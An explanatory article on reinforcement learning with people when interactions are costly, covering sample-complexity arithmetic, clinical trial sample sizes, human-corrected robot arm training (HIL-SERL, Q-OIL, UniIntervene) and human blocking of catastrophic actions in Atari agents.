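# Reinforcement learning with people when interactions are costly or few

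## Why the number of interactions matters when people are involved

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. The system acts, observes what happens next, receives a score for the outcome, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores later. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and chat assistants.

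Many of the best-known results in reinforcement learning come from settings where trials are easy to run. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give the example of a program that beat champion human drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, where a crash harms nobody, and then raced it with learning switched off. Trials with people are scarcer. Each one takes up part of a pupil's lesson, a patient's treatment or an operator's workday, and a person bears the consequences when the system takes a bad action.

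### The learning loop

An app might remind an office worker to get up and stretch. Twice a day, it either sends a reminder or stays silent, and this choice is the action. The state is the information the app has at that moment: the time of day, whether her calendar shows a meeting, and how many reminders she has had this week. The reward is a number that measures how good the outcome was, here the minutes she spends stretching in the next hour. The policy is the rule the app uses to choose an action in each state. An interaction is one round in which the app acts and observes what the worker does next.

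Reward covers only the next hour. A reminder might produce five minutes of stretching today and annoy the worker so much that she ignores the app all next week. To take account of this, researchers work with the value of a state, which is the total reward the system can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the present action, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. The system looks roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99. A contextual bandit is a learner that picks an action for the present situation and ignores its effects on later ones, which amounts to setting γ to zero.

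At the start the app has no data on which reminders work, so it has to try some. Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain to learn about them. A crude scheme picks a random action in, say, one decision out of ten. More careful schemes favour actions whose rewards are still uncertain.

Researchers use regret and sample complexity to measure how efficiently a method learns. Regret is the expected total reward of the best policy minus the expected total that the learner collects over the same period. If the best policy would bring six minutes of stretching per decision and the app averages four, then after 140 decisions the regret is 280 minutes. Gazi and colleagues point out that nobody can compute this figure in a live deployment, because the best policy is unknown. Sample complexity is the number of interactions a method needs before it has, with high probability, a policy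 close to the best one. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. An app that chooses between two options at random at every decision gathers clean data on both, but its user keeps missing out on some reward until the last day. The looser term sample efficiency describes how well a method performs for a given number of interactions.

The number of new interactions a method needs also depends on which data it can use. An on-policy method learns only from interactions that its current policy produced, so each change of policy calls for new ones. An off-policy method can learn from data that a different policy or a person produced. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such a system usually stores its past interactions and draws on all of them at each update, while still collecting more. Offline reinforcement learning uses only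 stored records and runs no new trials. Some researchers call this "batch" learning, but the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the term because it can also describe a system that gathers new data in rounds.

Levine and colleagues warn that many methods that can use off-policy data fail in offline learning, where those are the only data they get. Suppose the stretching app's records contain no reminder sent at seven in the morning. A learned value function may then greatly overestimate the value of such a reminder. A system that still interacts with people will send one and lower the estimate when it fails. An offline system cannot correct the mistake before deployment.

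### Four costs of an interaction

The number of interactions matters most obviously because each one takes a person's time. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* treats reinforcement learning as always involving people, even when the finished system runs alone, and it divides their work into four phases: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. During learning, someone may have to show the task, take over when the system errs, or judge which of two attempts was better. Such judgements need to be counted separately from the machine's own steps. A supervisor who watches a robot for an hour and presses a button ten times has given ten judgements. If the robot acts ten times a second, it has taken 36,000 steps in that hour. A method may need very few judgements but a great many steps, or the reverse.

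Interactions with a physical robot also take time and wear out its joints, cables and grippers. A faster processor does not make the arm move faster, and someone has to put the parts back between attempts. At one step per second, five million steps would take a robot 58 days without a break. Levine and colleagues list robotics, along with education and healthcare, among the fields where collecting data is expensive.

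Bad actions can also harm people. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Learn*, consider it generally infeasible to try exploratory treatments on patients solely to collect data. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, names classrooms and intensive care units as places where online trial and error is infeasible or unsafe. The harm tends to come early. Gazi and colleagues note that a method with a good long-run guarantee may still choose very poorly while it has little data, and in healthcare those first choices can have strong effects. Patients who receive those early treatments gain little from the better policy that emerges later.

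Fourth, people change as they interact with a system. They tire, get used to messages, adapt to the system or leave. HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks, cannot explore freely because too many prompts burden its users, dull their response and drive them away. Its first trial ran for 42 days with 37 adults and up to five randomised prompts a day. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reanalysed the data after excluding everyone who had never interacted with the app, which left 27 users. Prompts also change the users who stay, so a person's response to the hundredth reminder may reveal little about how a newcomer would respond.

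A simulator avoids most of this because engineers can reset it and copy it. They can save the state of a simulated game, try one action, then return to the saved state and try the other. Suppose the office worker ignored a reminder at ten o'clock. To find out what would have happened without the reminder, engineers would have to return her to ten o'clock with the same mood, workload and memory of earlier reminders. Since they cannot, each decision shows the result of only one action. Engineers can also run a thousand identical copies of a simulator at once, but a thousand office workers would all be somewhat different, and observing seventy days of habit in each of them would still take seventy days.

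### How many samples a small problem needs

For problems with a short, finite list of states and actions, theorists have worked out how the required number of samples grows. In the worst case it is of the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions available in each state, and γ is the discount factor. ε is the largest acceptable gap between the value of the learned policy and the best possible value. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so values run from 0 to 1/(1−γ).

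Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, derived this scaling for the related task of estimating how good each action is in each state. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, give the most recent proof for finding a policy. They report gaps in the proof of an earlier lower bound and supply a new one for methods that fix the number of samples in advance.

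The method they analyse is simple. It draws the same number of samples of the next state for every combination of state and action, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the best policy for the resulting model. The formula multiplies S by A because, in the worst case, data on one combination carry no information about any other. The ε² appears because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The cubed term reflects how far ahead the system looks, because totals over more steps vary more and small errors in the estimated probabilities add up.

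Now put in numbers. With 1,000 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gives 5,000 / (0.001 × 1), or 5 million samples, a thousand for each combination. The accuracy this buys is modest. Values can reach 10, so ε = 1 allows a shortfall of a tenth of the maximum. Changing one thing at a time shows where the cost lies:

| Setting | Order of samples |
|---|---|
| 1,000 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 | 5 million |
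| the same with 2,000 states | 10 million |
| the same with ε = 0.5 | 20 million |
| the same with γ = 0.99 and ε = 10 (still a tenth of the maximum) | 50 million |
| the same with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 | 5 billion |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which can be very large. Zurek and Chen's guarantee includes a factor of 37² times the logarithm of 16SA divided by the allowed probability of failure. With a 5% chance of failure, that factor is nearly 20,000, which raises the number of samples that provably suffices from 5 million to about 98 billion. The constants in such proofs are conservative, so the formula is a better guide to how the required number of samples grows than to how many people to recruit. In *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2020) report that with fewer than on the order of SA/(1−γ) samples, or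 50,000 in the example, no method can find a policy better than a random guess in the worst case.

The formula is too optimistic for work with people because it assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a fresh sample for any chosen state and action. A learner working with people can't choose to sample a patient in a particular condition, or an office worker who has had exactly six reminders and is in a bad mood. It has to wait until such states occur, and some rarely do.

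In another respect, the figure of 5 million samples is too pessimistic, because it covers the worst case. Real states often resemble each other, and a method that generalises between them needs fewer samples. It also helps to sample where it is still unclear which policy is better. Zhang and colleagues combined stored records with a simulator that they could query at chosen states. They tested this on three synthetic problems and one partly built on drug-response data. Targeted sampling needed 3 to 22 times fewer queries to certify a near-best policy than simpler ways of spreading the queries. Even a 22-fold saving on 5 million leaves more than 200,000 samples, which would take one person about 300 years to supply at two decisions a day.

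### What 140 decisions can show

A system that learns from people therefore has to address a much smaller question, such as whether a reminder raises the average reward, ignoring the states. Over 70 days, the stretching app makes 140 yes-or-no decisions per person. If it decides by coin flip, each option gets about 70 observations.

Medical researchers meet this problem whenever they plan a trial. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the standard formula for comparing two averages, in which n is the number of observations needed for each option:

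n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

σ is the standard deviation of the reward, a measure of how much it varies from one occasion to the next, and δ is the difference one wants to detect. The two z-values set the standard of proof. A two-sided test that gives a false alarm in 5% of cases has z₁ = 1.96, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real difference of size δ, has z₂ = 0.84. Their sum squared is about 7.85, and doubling it gives n ≈ 15.7σ²/δ².

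With 70 observations per option, the smallest detectable difference is σ × √(15.7/70), or about 0.47σ. If the worker's stretching time varies with a standard deviation of ten minutes, a reminder would have to add nearly five minutes before her own data could reliably show the effect. Many useful effects are smaller. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* that comparisons of two active methods of teaching health professionals often find differences of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.2σ, the app would need 393 observations per option, which would take 393 days at two decisions a day.

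Detecting a difference is even harder for an app that tries to help its user while it learns. If the app soon starts to favour reminders and sends them on 126 of the 140 occasions, only 14 occasions without a reminder are left for comparison, and the smallest detectable difference rises to about 0.79σ. If reminders are better, this app has lower regret than the coin-flipping one, but it produces weaker evidence that they work.

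Pooling data across people makes smaller differences detectable. With 72 users there are 5,040 observations per option, and the smallest detectable difference falls to σ × √(15.7/5,040), about 0.06σ, or a little over half a minute of stretching. This improvement depends on two assumptions.

Pooling data across users assumes that people respond alike. If reminders help half the users by 0.3σ and hurt the other half by the same amount, the average effect is zero, and a pooled analysis will find no effect even though the choice of whether to send reminders matters for every user. Gazi and colleagues describe pooling as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance, since estimates become more stable but move towards the average person. Partial pooling is a compromise that combines the group's data with each user's own data to estimate that user's response.

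The other assumption is that observations are independent. Answers from the same person usually resemble each other, and how much this matters depends on the design. If each user received only one option for the whole 70 days, the number of observations would have to be divided by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, the formula Naqvi and colleagues give for clustered data, where m is the number of observations per person and ICC measures how alike they are. With m = 140 and an ICC of 0.05, the 10,080 decisions provide as much information as about 1,270 independent ones, and the detectable difference goes back up from 0.06σ to 0.16σ. Flipping the coin again for each decision avoids most of this loss because stable differences between people cancel out, but the effect of one reminder can still carry over to the next. Pooled learning also makes users' records depend on each other, because the app uses everyone's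 history to choose each person's next action. Classical methods that assume the records are independent can then give wrong answers.

### Ways to save interactions

Designers can get more out of each interaction or replace some interactions with something cheaper. They can:

- reuse data, by learning many times from each stored interaction (the robot arm that learns assembly);
- use human help, by letting a person demonstrate the task, correct the system or block its actions (the robot arm and the Atari agents);
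- ask fewer questions, by training a reward model, a learned function that predicts which behaviour people prefer, on a limited number of human judgements (the simulated robot taught with video clips);
- simulate, by practising on a program that stands in for the person (the cooking game, the tutoring software and the exoskeletons);
- learn from records, by using decisions that people have already made (sepsis treatment);
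- pool people, by letting each user's data inform the choices made for others (the toothbrushing app).

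## A robot arm that learns assembly with a person correcting it

A robot arm inserting a memory card into a motherboard has to line the card up with a narrow slot and press with the right force. Too little force leaves the card loose, and slightly too much tilts it in the gripper. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained physical robot arms to do this and eleven other tasks, most of which took one to two and a half hours to learn. Their system, HIL-SERL, needs few robot steps because it learns many times from each stored step and because a person helps. The person first demonstrates the task, then watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck.

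### Preparing the robot

The robot first needs a way to recognise success. An operator steers the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls movement in three dimensions, and presses a button when the part is in place. About ten runs, which take five minutes, yield roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of other moments. The team uses these images to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether a new image shows the finished task. During practice the robot receives a reward only when the classifier detects success. The operator only has to indicate whether the task is done, whereas some other methods learn a reward from people's comparisons of video clips.

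The classifiers were right on 95 to 99% of test images. The remaining errors matter because the robot learns whatever earns the reward. If the classifier counts a card resting on top of the slot as a success, the robot can learn to leave it there. Operators therefore collect extra images of cases that the classifier gets wrong. For one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, a person judged every attempt instead of a classifier. Training took 10,000 robot steps at 20 steps per attempt, so it required about 500 human judgements.

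The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task. Two design choices reduce what the robot still has to learn. The robot processes its camera images with a network that has already learned to pick out shapes from ordinary photographs, so it does not use its own training steps to learn this. It also measures its gripper's position relative to where the attempt began, so it can apply what it learns in one place to another.

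### Learning from stored steps

Ten times a second, the policy chooses a small movement of the gripper. The system stores each step as a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. It trains two networks on these records. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

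For each stored step, the system computes a target and moves the critic's estimate towards it:

target = r + γ × Q̄(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the current policy in state s′

critic loss = average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

Q̄ is a copy of the critic that changes slowly, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. The target adds the reward just received to the estimated value of what the robot would do next. Over many updates, the reward for a finished task raises the estimates for the steps that led up to it, one step further back each time.

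The actor then shifts towards actions with high estimates:

actor loss = −average of [Q(s, a) + α × H(π)], with a drawn from the current policy π

H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely its choices vary. The system adjusts the weight α automatically. The entropy term keeps the robot exploring, because a policy that always makes the same movement has low entropy, which increases the loss.

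The critic's target does not depend on who chose action a, so HIL-SERL can learn off-policy from a person's movements and from the robot's own older steps. It keeps one buffer for demonstrations and another for the robot's practice, and draws half of every training batch from each. Twenty ten-second demonstrations would fill 2,000 steps, while the robot had taken 32,000 steps by the end of training on the memory card task. At that point, ignoring corrections, each demonstrated step is sampled 16 times as often as each practice step.

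The operator can take over at any moment with the SpaceMouse, replacing the robot's actions with their own. The system stores the steps taken during a correction in both buffers, while the robot's own steps before and after go only into the practice buffer. Corrections therefore get the same extra weight as demonstrations, and they cover the awkward positions this particular robot gets into, which demonstrations often lack.

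Luo and colleagues contrast this with HG-DAgger, which also collects corrections but trains the robot to copy them as the right answer. HIL-SERL adds the corrections to the robot's experience, and its critic can learn to rate a different movement higher if it reaches the reward sooner. The discount factor alone gives the robot an incentive to become faster than its teacher. With γ = 0.97, the setting for the memory card, a reward 83 steps away is discounted to 0.08 of its value, and one 48 steps away to 0.23. The copying robot took 8.3 seconds, or 83 steps, and the HIL-SERL robot took 4.8 seconds, or 48 steps.

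### Why long corrections can mislead the critic

Luo and colleagues warn operators against steering for long stretches until the task succeeds, because this makes value estimates too high and training unstable, especially early on. They do not explain why this happens, but the critic's target may account for it.

Q is supposed to measure how well the robot would do if it kept following its own policy. Suppose the robot brings the card to the slot at a bad angle, and the operator takes over and seats it 60 steps later. Every stored step of the correction leads to success. The target for each step depends on the value of the action that the robot's policy would choose next. The robot has rarely acted in those positions, so the critic estimates this value from similar examples. Nearly all of these are the operator's successful movements, so the estimate is high. Further updates carry the high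 value back to the moment of the takeover, and then to the robot's action that produced the bad angle. That action may end up with a value of up to 0.97⁶⁰, or about 0.16, although the robot alone would have failed and the true value is close to zero.

A short correction causes less overestimation. The operator straightens the card and lets go, and the robot then either seats it or fails. Both results go into the data, and a failure lowers the inflated estimate. Luo and colleagues still gave long corrections at the start, when the robot could do little by itself, and shortened them as it improved.

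### Results

Each of the twelve policies trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in all of its 100 test attempts. For comparison, the team also trained policies by imitation, using HG-DAgger on ten tasks with the same number of training attempts and a similar number of corrections. For Jenga and flipping an object in a pan, where it is impractical for a person to take over, the policies learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively. On average, the imitation policies succeeded in 49.7% of attempts and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL.

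| Task | Training time (hours) | Robot steps | Success with imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 1.5 | 32,000 | 29% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| USB plug, grasp and insertion | 2.5 | 50,000 | 26% | 13.4 / 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 28,000 | 95% | 7.2 / 4.2 |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 | 36,000 | 41% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
| Timing belt, two arms | 6 | 108,000 | 2% | 9.1 / 7.2 |
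| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 25,000 | 46% | 3.9 / 3.8 |

These step counts are far below the 5 million samples that the worst-case formula gave for a small problem with 1,000 states, even though camera images allow vastly more states. At ten steps a second, the robot moved for 53 minutes to take 32,000 steps, and resets, pauses and computation filled the rest of the hour and a half.

A robot that succeeds in all 100 test attempts may still fail sometimes. If it failed 3% of the time, it would still get through 100 attempts without a failure about one time in 20, so the tests cannot rule out a failure rate that high. There is less evidence for the longest job, in which three policies in a row assembled an IKEA shelf. The robot succeeded in 10 out of 10 attempts, and the imitation policies in 1 out of 10.

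The team retrained the robot on three tasks without some of the human help, to find out which parts mattered. They gave the version trained without corrections 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number.

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copying 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
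| HIL-SERL, demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without human data the robot learned nothing, presumably because random movements almost never seat a card and earn a reward. The benefit of corrections depended on the task. Demonstrations were enough for flipping, which is a single practised motion. The dashboard task requires two arms to grasp a part, lift it together and line up several pins, and reinforcement learning from demonstrations alone did worse on it than plain copying. Demonstrations show the task going well, so a robot that drifts away from them has little data on how to recover.

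Luo and colleagues also plotted where the gripper went during training on the memory card task. The paths gradually formed a funnel that narrowed toward the slot. Inside the funnel, small changes of action made a large difference to the estimated value, so the critic's estimates separated good movements from bad ones where precision mattered. Under HG-DAgger the paths stayed more spread out. The difference fits the idea that the robot learned to recover from its own small errors, but a plot of one task can't establish that the funnel caused the perfect scores.

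The tasks were narrow. The memory card's starting position varied by 4 centimetres and 6 degrees, and the dashboard's by 2 centimetres. In several tasks the robot began with the part already in its gripper. The team also moved the motherboard during insertion and forced grippers open. The robots often recovered, but the team presents these trials as examples, without success rates. The team did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings, and training for each new task starts from scratch.

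An operator had to watch throughout training to know when to take over, even though the share of steps under human control fell to zero by the end. On five of the twelve tasks, a person also reset the parts between attempts. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes current systems of this kind as needing a skilled operator who monitors training continuously. A HIL-SERL run therefore takes an hour or more of one person's attention for each task, however few corrections that person makes.

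### How good the corrections are

HIL-SERL gives human corrections extra weight, which makes sense if people's actions are usually better than the robot's. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with eight participants familiar with steering robots. Each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

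The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with a critic that estimated how good any action was. They used the critic to compare the robot's actions just before a takeover with its actions at other times, and the ratings were about equal. But the robot's progress over the preceding steps differed. People took over after the estimated value of the robot's position had stopped rising or begun to fall. They seemed to react to a lack of progress much more than to a single bad move.

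The people's help was of mixed quality. The reference critic rated the person's action above the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. The researchers also estimated how many steps from the goal each action left the robot. On average, actions in demonstrations left it 1.91 times as far away as the best available action would have, and actions in corrections left it 3.16 times as far. Of the stretches under human control, 83% made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% moved the robot further from the goal.

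Part of this gap may come from the reference critic, which learned from one policy's experience and is least reliable for movements that policy seldom made. If the policy grasps an object from the left, a person who grasps it from the right may get a low score even if their plan is sound. Teegavarapu and colleagues think that people and robots often settled on different workable solutions. Seeing the scene only through two camera views on a screen may also have made people clumsier than they would be beside a real arm. And a correction can be useful even if many of its movements are poor, because it takes the robot out of a position where it was stuck.

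Still, the result weakens the case for copying corrections exactly. In another simulated test, Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the corrector's skill. Imitation methods learned about as well as the others when the corrector always succeeded, but fell behind when it was weaker. How closely a robot should follow its supervisor therefore depends on the supervisor's skill.

Experiments with people are slow, so many teams use a human model, a program that stands in for the person during training. Existing human models often take over when the robot's current action is bad. For this study, Teegavarapu and colleagues built one that takes over when progress has stalled. It ranked six learning methods in the same order as real supervision by four participants did, which the older type of model failed to do. A model can apparently be good enough to compare methods even if it predicts individual takeovers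 poorly. This one flagged 61% of the steps at which people were in control, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were correct.

### Two critics instead of one

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. Every step under human control earns a small bonus b on top of the task reward, so the robot tends to try similar movements in similar positions. If the correction was poor, the task reward can later outweigh the bonus.

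With a single critic, the bonus would also reward the mistakes that made the person step in. Suppose the robot fumbles a grasp and the operator then steers for 20 steps. With the researchers' settings of b = 0.025 and γ = 0.99, the discounted bonuses over those steps add up to about 0.46. The fumble came one step earlier, so the critic's target for it includes the discounted value of what followed. If the critic rates the robot's next actions the same as the person's, the bonuses raise the fumble's value by about 0.45, nearly half the reward of 1 for finishing the task. The robot would then learn to fumble because the help that follows earns bonuses. Long corrections in HIL-SERL probably inflate estimates in the same way, except that the value passed back to earlier steps comes from the task reward.

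Q-OIL prevents this with two critics:

task critic target = r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic target = r + b + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

The task critic never receives the bonus. The optimistic critic adds it for the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the task critic. A human-controlled step therefore gets only its own bonus, and the fumble before it gets none. The policy follows the optimistic critic and is also mildly encouraged to copy the person's actions. As the robot needs less help, corrections make up a smaller share of the stored data, so the bonus has less influence.

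The second critic removes only the leak caused by the bonus. The task critic still learns from successes that a person brought about, so the advice against long corrections also applies to Q-OIL.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the separation by varying the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation. With two critics, success stayed stable over the whole range, but with one it fell as the bonus grew. In a toy problem on a 20-by-20 grid, the single critic overestimated the value of every square the learner had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck before reaching the goal.

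With real supervisors, Q-OIL outperformed five other methods on two simulated tasks. The researchers report that on three tasks with a physical arm, its success rates were 10 to 50% higher than competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. They also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained robot policy for two arms. The improved policy put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning never did. The operator steered 18.1% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25.2% with the other method.

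These comparisons are small. One person supervised all the training on the physical single-arm tasks, and some tests had only ten attempts. HIL-SERL did badly, but training was limited to at most 10,000 robot steps, while Luo and colleagues used at least 18,000 for every task except Jenga. The results therefore suggest that Q-OIL learns faster when steps are very few, but they don't show that it ends up with a better policy when more steps are allowed.

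### Reducing the operator's work

Three methods from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore are designed to reduce how much the operator has to steer. All three build on HIL-SERL, which is also their baseline.

*E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) selects which stored steps the policy learns from. The researchers observed that some steps make a policy's entropy collapse, so the robot settles on one way of moving before it has tried others. Their method estimates how strongly each step in a batch would change the entropy. It then leaves out of the policy update the top 10%, which could end exploration early, and the bottom 5%, which teach the policy almost nothing. Most of the discarded steps came from human corrections, which fits the finding from Q-OIL that much of this advice is poor.

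UniIntervene replaces some of the person's corrections with automatic ones. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, train a network to estimate the value V of the robot's position and compute a risk score from its recent history:

risk = (1 − V) × weighted sum over recent steps of (ε − gain in V at that step)

ε is the gain per step in an attempt that is going well. One bad moment barely changes the score, but a long stall raises it, and the factor 1 − V lowers it when the task is nearly done. Q-OIL's participants seemed to respond to a similar signal. When the score passes a threshold, the program searches its records for a similar earlier takeover and picks a good position that the robot reached later in that run. A recovery policy then steers the arm there. The program can do this only because people corrected the robot in earlier runs.

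The successor, UniIntervene++, keeps learning when to help while the robot improves. Lin and colleagues give the system three choices: let the robot's policy act, steer the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, or run a program built from ready-made movements for the task. Each use of assistance incurs a small penalty, so the system learns to avoid unnecessary help. It also periodically withholds assistance for a while to measure what the robot can do alone. A person can still take over for safety.

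The figures below are the authors' own. Each row compares a method with HIL-SERL on that study's tasks.

| Method | Steps under human control, HIL-SERL / new method | Success, HIL-SERL / new method |
|---|---|---|
| E2HiL, six tasks | 59.4% / 50.0% | 66.7% / 84.2% |
| UniIntervene, five tasks | 34.3% / 14.6% | 81% / 88% |
| UniIntervene++, five tasks | 54.0% / 0.8% | 83.7% / 89.7% |

With E2HiL, the operator still steers half the time. UniIntervene was tested on only 100 attempts per method, so chance could easily produce its gain of 7 percentage points in success. The reductions in human control are much larger, but the results for the baseline, HIL-SERL, vary widely. Both UniIntervene papers had the same type of arm wipe a whiteboard, yet the operator controlled 30.5% of the steps with HIL-SERL in the first paper and 63.1% in the second. These percentages are hard to compare across studies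 because they depend heavily on the set-up and on how readily an operator steps in.

It also leaves out some of the human work. An operator who steers only 0.8% of the steps must still be ready to stop the arm throughout the session. UniIntervene++ moves other work to before training, because its program of ready-made movements needs a plan for each task and a way of locating the objects. This preparation is worthwhile if it serves many training runs. If a robot has to learn a single part once, an hour of corrections may be less work.

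### Limiting the force of mistakes

A robot that explores will sometimes drive a part into a surface. HIL-SERL makes such mistakes less harmful through the controller beneath the policy. The policy sends a target position ten times a second, and an impedance controller moves the arm towards it, updating a thousand times a second. This controller makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to the target. Leaving out two correction terms, the force is

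F = k_p × e + k_d × (rate of change of e)

where e is the gap between the arm and its target, k_p is the stiffness of the spring and k_d the strength of the damper. The arm gives way a little on contact. But if the policy sets a target far beyond an obstacle, e stays large and the arm keeps pushing hard. With an illustrative stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 20 centimetres inside a table produces 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms.

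Luo and colleagues limit that force by capping the gap at a distance Δ, because a softer spring would make the arm too imprecise for a narrow slot. With a cap of one centimetre, the spring in the example pushes with at most 10 newtons, however extreme the policy's command. With the damper included, the total force can't exceed k_p × Δ + 2k_d × Δ × f, where f is the controller's frequency. The arm remains as stiff and accurate as before near the target. After training, the robot assembled a motherboard and the computer started, which the team takes as evidence that practice had not damaged the delicate parts.

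The cap does not apply to Jenga and flipping, where the policy commands forces directly because the arm has to accelerate quickly. Teegavarapu and colleagues added a different limit on their physical arm, keeping all its movements inside a fixed box.

Limits on force and position also don't take into account how an action affects the task, so a robot can drop a circuit board or pull out the wrong cable while staying within them. Preventing such mistakes requires someone to recognise a dangerous action and block it before the robot carries it out, as people did for learning agents in Atari games.

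## Atari agents whose dangerous actions a person blocks

A robot that learns by trial and error may have to drop a circuit board to learn not to drop one. Safe exploration is the problem of learning from new experience without making mistakes that cause unacceptable harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Trial without Error* for model-free agents, which learn from rewards without modeling how their surroundings work. Such an agent does not learn to avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received a low reward.

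The researchers call an action catastrophic if a human supervisor would find it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a supervisor could let a car that is learning to drive go too slowly, but could never let it hit a pedestrian.

Practising in a simulator avoids the harm only if the simulator reproduces dangerous situations accurately. That is hard when people are involved, because they change their behaviour in response to the system. Demonstrations give the agent a safer starting policy, but the agent won't copy them perfectly, and later reinforcement learning can introduce dangerous actions that weren't in the demonstrations.

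### Why a limit on average harm permits disasters

Researchers often write safety into the learning problem as a constrained decision process. At each step the system receives a cost c, which measures harm, as well as the reward r. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, subject to

expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d

where d is the largest acceptable expected cost. Suppose an injury costs 1 and, leaving discounting aside, the limit is 0.001 per session. A policy that injures someone in one session out of a thousand meets the limit. So does a policy that causes an accident a thousand times worse in one session out of a million. The limit applies to the average over all sessions, so it does not rule out a disaster in any particular one.

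Setting d to zero would rule out every policy that could cause harm, but the learner would still have to find out which actions are harmful. Lagrangian methods, for example, train the system on r − λc and raise the weight λ while the average cost exceeds the limit. Without prior knowledge, they have to estimate that cost from harm that has already happened. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats human supervision as a complement to such methods in driving.

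### Blocking by a person, then by a classifier

Saunders and colleagues have a person check each action the agent proposes before it takes effect in the game. If the action is catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The person only has to recognise and avert danger, whereas an operator who corrects a robot arm shows it how to do the task.

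The researchers recorded each proposed action and whether the person blocked it. After 4.5 hours, they paused the game and used these records to train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions from the screen images. The Blocker gives each action a score and blocks those above a threshold. Since a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, the threshold can start very low and rise only until the agent can learn the game. The Blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training. It keeps checking actions throughout, so it can still block a dangerous one that the agent tries late in training.

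Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers chose certain game events to treat as catastrophes. Two of the authors watched the agents play, with the game slowed down.

| Game | Event declared catastrophic | No oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
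| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

The agents in Pong and Space Invaders also learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the learned Blocker reduced deaths about fiftyfold but did not eliminate them.

The researchers chose catastrophes that a single action can avert at the last moment. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. But the decisive error behind a lost point may have come hundreds of frames earlier, when the action looked harmless. A supervisor who checks one action at a time would need much more skill to prevent such errors.

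### Why a penalty alone did not work

The team also trained agents that received the penalty but were free to take the catastrophic action once the person had stopped watching. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total reward an agent could earn in a game, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to fall to zero in any of the games.

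In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned while it trains on other data. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience no longer contains the mistake, so further updates can erase what it learned about the penalty until it tries the action again.

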